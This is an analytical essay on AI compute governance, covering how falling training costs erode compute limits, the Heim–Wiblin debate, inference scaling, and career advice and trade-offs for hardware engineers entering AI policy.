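Even perfect enforcement would not keep a given AI capability out of reach forever, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. This is an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the compute required for a given level of performance falls threefold a year. A task that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵ / 3⁵, or about 4.1 × 10²² FLOP, after five years. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

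| Assumed fall in required compute | FLOP needed after five years | A100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 3.1 × 10²³ | 322 |
| Threefold a year | 4.1 × 10²² | 42 |
| Tenfold a year | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 1, for about nine days |

The twofold rate, which Heim used in 2023, came from research on computer vision. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute required for language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their uncertainty range was roughly 5 to 14 months (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). A threefold annual fall is therefore a reasonable assumption based on models up to 2023, but progress may well have sped up since then. A limit that covers a handful of companies today could miss a small business five years later.

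Heim distinguished two effects of better algorithms: more actors can reach a given capability (the access effect), and leading developers can get more from the compute they have (the performance effect). In the threefold case, a leader still using 10²⁵ FLOP after five years would get a model that would previously have required 2.4 × 10²⁷. If its compute also grew fourfold a year, it would be using about 10²⁸ FLOP, and its lead over anyone with a fixed compute budget would be larger than before. Heim developed the argument with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which concluded that large developers would probably discover dangerous capabilities first, giving governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

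Wiblin doubted that this would be enough. He asked when somebody could train a model like GPT-4, which reportedly cost over $100 million, for $100,000. That thousandfold reduction requires about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halved the cost every year and cheaper hardware halved it every two years. Together these make one and a half halvings a year, so the reduction would take between six and seven years, though Heim said seven to eight. He expected it to take longer in practice because new ideas might become harder to find and leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Memory was also growing more slowly than processing speed, and a large model of the time needed half a terabyte or more, while a single AI chip had 40 to 80 gigabytes.

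Wiblin replied that when costs fall exponentially, an obstacle that makes the task four times harder causes a delay of only a year or two. Outsiders could also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. He thought compute governance might work for five or ten years, after which governments would have to control hardware much more strictly or accept that everybody could have these models.

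Heim did not really dispute the time limit. Compute governance "buys us a couple of more years", he said, and to "stop access forever" was too high a burden for any policy. He hoped that responsible developers would use their better models to defend everybody else, and noted that most people have no wish to cause harm. He also admitted that some kinds of attack greatly favour the attacker. This seems to be where the two men disagree. The performance effect concerns a relative lead, but a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous however good the leader's model is. A lead of a few years could be very valuable if there is a good defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws first, but otherwise it mostly delays the problem.

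Later evidence on efficiency favours Wiblin on timing. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months and hardware improves at the rate Heim gives, the thousandfold reduction takes about five years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how a capability becomes worth acquiring for more people as its cost falls, which widens the gap between those who want it and those whom a government is prepared to let have it. The time available therefore depends partly on how useful the capability is, as well as on how quickly its cost falls.

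Developers have also begun to use much more compute after the initial training, for example by letting a model work on a problem for longer. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if this mostly happens when customers use the model, it could undermine rules based on training compute and reduce the need for power-intensive data centres. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP could still become dangerous if somebody used enough compute to run it. The effects are less clear if developers use the extra compute in training.

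This weakens training-compute limits, but it partly supports Heim's reply to Wiblin. Large companies can afford to run thousands of copies of a model or let it work for weeks, while someone who trains a capable model cheaply may not be able to. That advantage matters for harms that need scale, such as a long hacking campaign, but much less for those that need only one good answer. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, Heim and Leonie Koessler had already proposed using training compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and basing decisions about safety measures on tests of what each model can do.

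## Advice to hardware engineers, and how far Heim's career supports it

Compute governance needs people to choose the chip limits, design the licence checks and work out how soon cheaper training will undermine both. In June 2023 Heim told Wiblin and Harris that think tanks, governments and the governance teams of AI companies all lacked technical people for this work. He urged engineers to try it and gave them fairly specific advice on how to do so.

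### What Heim recommended

Heim advised students to learn how AI chips work "to a good degree" by studying electrical engineering with a focus on computer engineering. Most would not need to know in detail how factories make chips. But he wanted people with that knowledge to join the American government at once, because they could tell which steps in the supply chain were critical and which would matter next.

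Heim thought students should start with the technical side because learning governance afterwards is easier than the reverse. He had learned them in that order himself, so he had no experience of the alternative. He is probably right about mathematics and circuit design, which are hard to learn in one's spare time. But a lawyer might reply that learning how an agency writes a rule that survives a court challenge also takes years.

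Heim also told engineers not to get too attached to what they knew. A compiler engineer works on the software that turns programs into instructions for a chip. In policy, that engineer would no longer build compilers, but would still know how software reaches the hardware and could help improve export controls. Heim thought engineers' way of solving problems was their most transferable skill. In late 2023, he wrote in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a reading list named after his 2021 series, that an in-depth understanding of AI chip architecture was "probably not relevant for most projects".

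When Heim was writing policy, the knowledge he missed most was practical, such as how many chips a training cluster has, how they connect and how much energy they use. People at AI labs often could not tell him because the information was confidential.

Engineering habits can also get in the way. Heim complained that many engineers spend their entire careers on one part of a machine, so nobody sees the whole. A reader's comment below Baker's *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an early guide to such careers, describes a worse problem. Engineers helped design the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions. They reportedly wanted it closer to perfect than the governments required, which held up the negotiations and let opponents argue that the monitoring was not good enough.

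Much of Heim's own work was translating between specialists and policymakers, where small facts can matter a lot. *Techies Wanted*, another guide for technical people, describes an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning a model takes only a small fraction of the compute needed to train it. Anyone who can download a model can therefore remove its safeguards with little compute. After learning this, the policymaker came to favour restricting the open release of some models. The story is second-hand, but any machine-learning student could have supplied the fact.

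The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model on about 2,000 GPUs. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk at a conference on technical AI policy in Washington, Heim (2025) recalled that people compared this with the 100,000 GPUs OpenAI's chief executive had mentioned and concluded that compute, and therefore export controls, no longer mattered. He thought they were wrong. An engineer would first ask whether the two numbers measured the same thing, since a company usually has many more chips in total than it uses for one training run.

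Heim suggested that working engineers test their fit by reading, picking an open question, and then taking a sabbatical or a fellowship. GovAI ran three-month fellowships, and TechCongress placed technical people in congressional offices. Anyone who disliked the work could return to engineering. He promised to publish a list of research questions within two months and asked listeners to hold him to it. After an update that November, his reading list still had a placeholder in the entry for these questions, though he may have published them elsewhere.

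Heim qualified his advice by saying that AI governance "can absorb all kinds of talents", including lawyers and economists, and that he might be overemphasising technical skills because of his own background. His advice therefore concerns which skills were scarcest in 2023 and does not imply that an economist should retrain as an engineer.

### How much hardware knowledge the jobs need

80,000 Hours has published two career reviews that seem to disagree about how much technical expertise people need. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote *AI hardware* in 2023, as a contractor according to the institute's notice, *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He thought that the most needed expertise comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware, and that this path would not suit most people. *Technical governance*,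 from 2026, says many roles need less technical expertise than people assume. A bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington, and being able to explain technical ideas to non-experts often matters more than working at the research frontier.

Grunewald and the 2026 review mostly describe different jobs. Grunewald's list includes building prototypes of new security features for chips and working out whether hardware-enabled mechanisms are feasible. The review covers the whole field, including people who advise officials or brief a senator's staff, and it names hardware as one of two areas where deep expertise is unusually valuable. Grunewald accepted that an education in computer hardware may be enough to give a newcomer a significant advantage in Washington.

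The earlier examples of chip policy divide in a similar way. An analyst had to read a datasheet and do one multiplication to see why the A800 escaped the 2022 limit, but would need years of experience in hardware security to judge whether an operating licence would withstand an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory. Someone with a general technical degree could learn the first job fairly quickly, but would have to rely on specialists for the second.

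Estimates of the size of the field are rough. Baker reported that 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing technical work in AI governance with a focus on large-scale risks in 2022. In mid-2023, Grunewald estimated 10 to 20 in compute governance, plus 3 to 12 forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware. He asked around, tallied the people he knew of, and allowed for some he had missed. In May 2025, Heim told an audience of 200 or 300 at one event that this was "still not plenty enough". The field has grown, but these figures don't show by how much, since many people at a conference work on something else.

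Grunewald's contacts agreed that this small field strongly needed hardware experts in 2023, but they were less sure that the need would last five years or that the field needed more than a few. He noted that some aspects of AI hardware had no expert among people working on catastrophic risks, so one person who knew such a subject could add a lot. A second or third expert in the same subject would presumably add much less.

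*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 survey of hiring evidence, reports a high need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. It lists AI hardware among the useful specialisms. The evidence for that high need is unpublished, though, and the survey's conclusions about governance are less certain than those about any other part of the field. A few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. This may mean that qualified applicants are scarce, or that the programmes' standards are too high.

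### What the move costs

An engineer who moves into policy will usually earn much less, and 80,000 Hours warns that the gap widens with seniority. Jobs that depend on government funding, political appointments or short contracts are also less secure. Some policy jobs are less technical than they sound and are mostly writing and meetings. Heim said many TechCongress fellows left government because companies like Google offered better conditions.

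Some American government jobs require citizenship, and many in intelligence and defence require a security clearance, which takes time and is hard to get. These requirements rule out many foreign engineers. Work on American policy also often means living in Washington, and work on EU policy means living in Brussels. Heim was finishing his first year in Washington when he gave his talk in May 2025.

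Fellowships are also a less reliable test than they were in 2023, when Heim promised that people would welcome engineers "with open arms". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many technical research fellowships now accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and that governance programmes are similarly selective. An applicant with a 3 per cent chance at each of five programmes would have about a 14 per cent chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions were independent (1 − 0.97⁵). A rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether somebody would be good at the work. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a technical governance fellowship in summer 2026 and does not plan another soon. It found that promising researchers had already spent significant time learning about the field before they joined such a programme. For most engineers, the practical test is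 probably a few weeks of evening reading followed by a short analysis that an expert is willing to criticise.

Grunewald suggests working for Nvidia or another chip company to gain experience, but warns that this could speed up AI progress. Heim had rejected the same work for much the same reason. Grunewald also worries that engineers who get used to industry salaries may never leave, and suggests that they save more than usual or donate everything above a set amount. One engineer would probably contribute little to Nvidia's progress, so a couple of years there may be justified for somebody who then leaves, but the job is much harder to justify for somebody who plans to leave and never does.

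The policies themselves can do harm, and good technical work makes a harmful policy more effective. Restricting compute could raise tensions between countries or concentrate power in a few companies, and bad actors could exploit a system for monitoring chips. In another comment on Baker's guide, a software engineer who had moved into policy complained that its list of useful tools did not say who would use them. An engineer who builds a location check for one government cannot control what the next government does with it.

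### Whether a long degree still makes sense

Heim assumed that students had time to follow his advice. He was asked whom he would like to hire in five years, that is, in 2028. In May 2026, Qureshi interviewed Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, about how to plan a career if AI advances very quickly. Todd cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that there is a 60 per cent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. A student who starts a three-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate after that, in 2030.

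A simple model helps to show what the decision depends on. Suppose that useful work is possible for another H years, that a degree takes T years, and that it makes somebody k times as useful per year. Studying first is better if:

k × (H − T) > H, which means H > kT / (k − 1)

| How much more useful the training makes you | Three-year degree pays if work lasts over | Five-year degree pays if work lasts over |
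|---|---|---|
| Twice | 6 years | 10 years |
| Three times | 4.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Ten times | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |

In 2023, Wiblin guessed that compute governance might work for five or ten years, which leaves two to seven years. A three-year degree that triples someone's usefulness may or may not be worth the time, and a five-year degree would probably finish too late. A three-month fellowship that makes a working engineer 20 per cent more useful is worth the time if the work lasts more than 18 months.

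The model is crude because it treats every year as equally important, although decisions made soon may matter more, and ignores any policy work a student does alongside the degree. Automating AI research would not immediately end the need for people who understand chips, and governments might want more of them at that point. On the other hand, AI may become good enough to answer most of an official's technical questions. Todd expects relationships and messy judgement calls to hold their value for longer, which would favour the translator over the specialist, but officials would still need somebody who could tell when the AI's analysis of a chip was wrong.

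Todd did not think everybody should plan for the fastest scenario, because people differ in how much they can influence the next two years. A new graduate has little influence over them whatever happens, while a senior official may have a great deal. He also thought people with existing skills could move into AI risk work within months, which makes Heim's advice more urgent for a mid-career hardware engineer. Computer engineering is still a reasonable choice for an eighteen-year-old, because the skills are useful in many other jobs, but compute governance alone is a weak reason to choose it.

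### One career as evidence

Heim's career shows that a hardware engineer can move into compute governance, but not how often such moves succeed. Estimating that would require knowing how many engineers tried something similar and what happened to them, and nobody interviews the people who looked into compute before Heim and never finished a project. The available success rates also leave people out. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but that figure excludes the applicants it rejected.

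Heim also had good timing. The field was nearly empty in 2021, so one series on a forum was enough to make him one of its main authors, and the American chip restrictions a year later gave him a much larger audience. An engineer who wrote an equally good series today would be competing with established teams, but those teams also offer jobs that hardly existed when Heim started. A competent newcomer can probably enter the field more easily now, but becoming the leading expert is much harder.

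Other people have come to compute governance from different backgrounds. AI Frontiers' *Erich Grunewald* lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering, a master's in interaction design and a past job as a software engineer. He now works on export controls and data-centre security at IAPS. His training resembles Heim's, but the biography mentions no job in hardware. In 2023 he co-wrote an introduction to Chinese chipmaking with Phenicie, a researcher whose earlier graduate work was related to quantum computing hardware.

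Yannick Muehlhaeuser studies hardware-enabled mechanisms and AI verification at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The institute's page on him, *Yannick Muehlhaeuser*, lists two physics degrees, graduate research on interpreting neural networks, and earlier work on space governance, but no training in hardware engineering. Chris Miller, who discussed chip exports with Heim on ChinaTalk in 2025, is a historian. Heim recommends his book *Chip War* in the reading list.

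Apart from Miller, they all have quantitative degrees, which fits the 2026 review's account of what the field needs. Only some have a background in hardware, and none of these biographies describes anything like Heim's years with embedded systems. Four people are too few to show which background works best, and all four succeeded. But their careers count against the idea that people need a career in hardware before working on chip policy.

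None of the career guides presents Heim's path as one to copy. Grunewald's review recommends the 80,000 Hours interview but draws no lesson from it. The podcast episode *AI compute governance with Lennart Heim* comes closest. After covering his route into governance, it spends about 20 minutes on who suits the work, how to test one's fit, and how to choose between governance and technical research.

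The guides are not independent of Heim either. 80,000 Hours thanks him for comments on drafts of its 2026 review, and Baker thanks him for feedback on the 2022 guide. In his reading list, Heim refers people who want career advice to 80,000 Hours.
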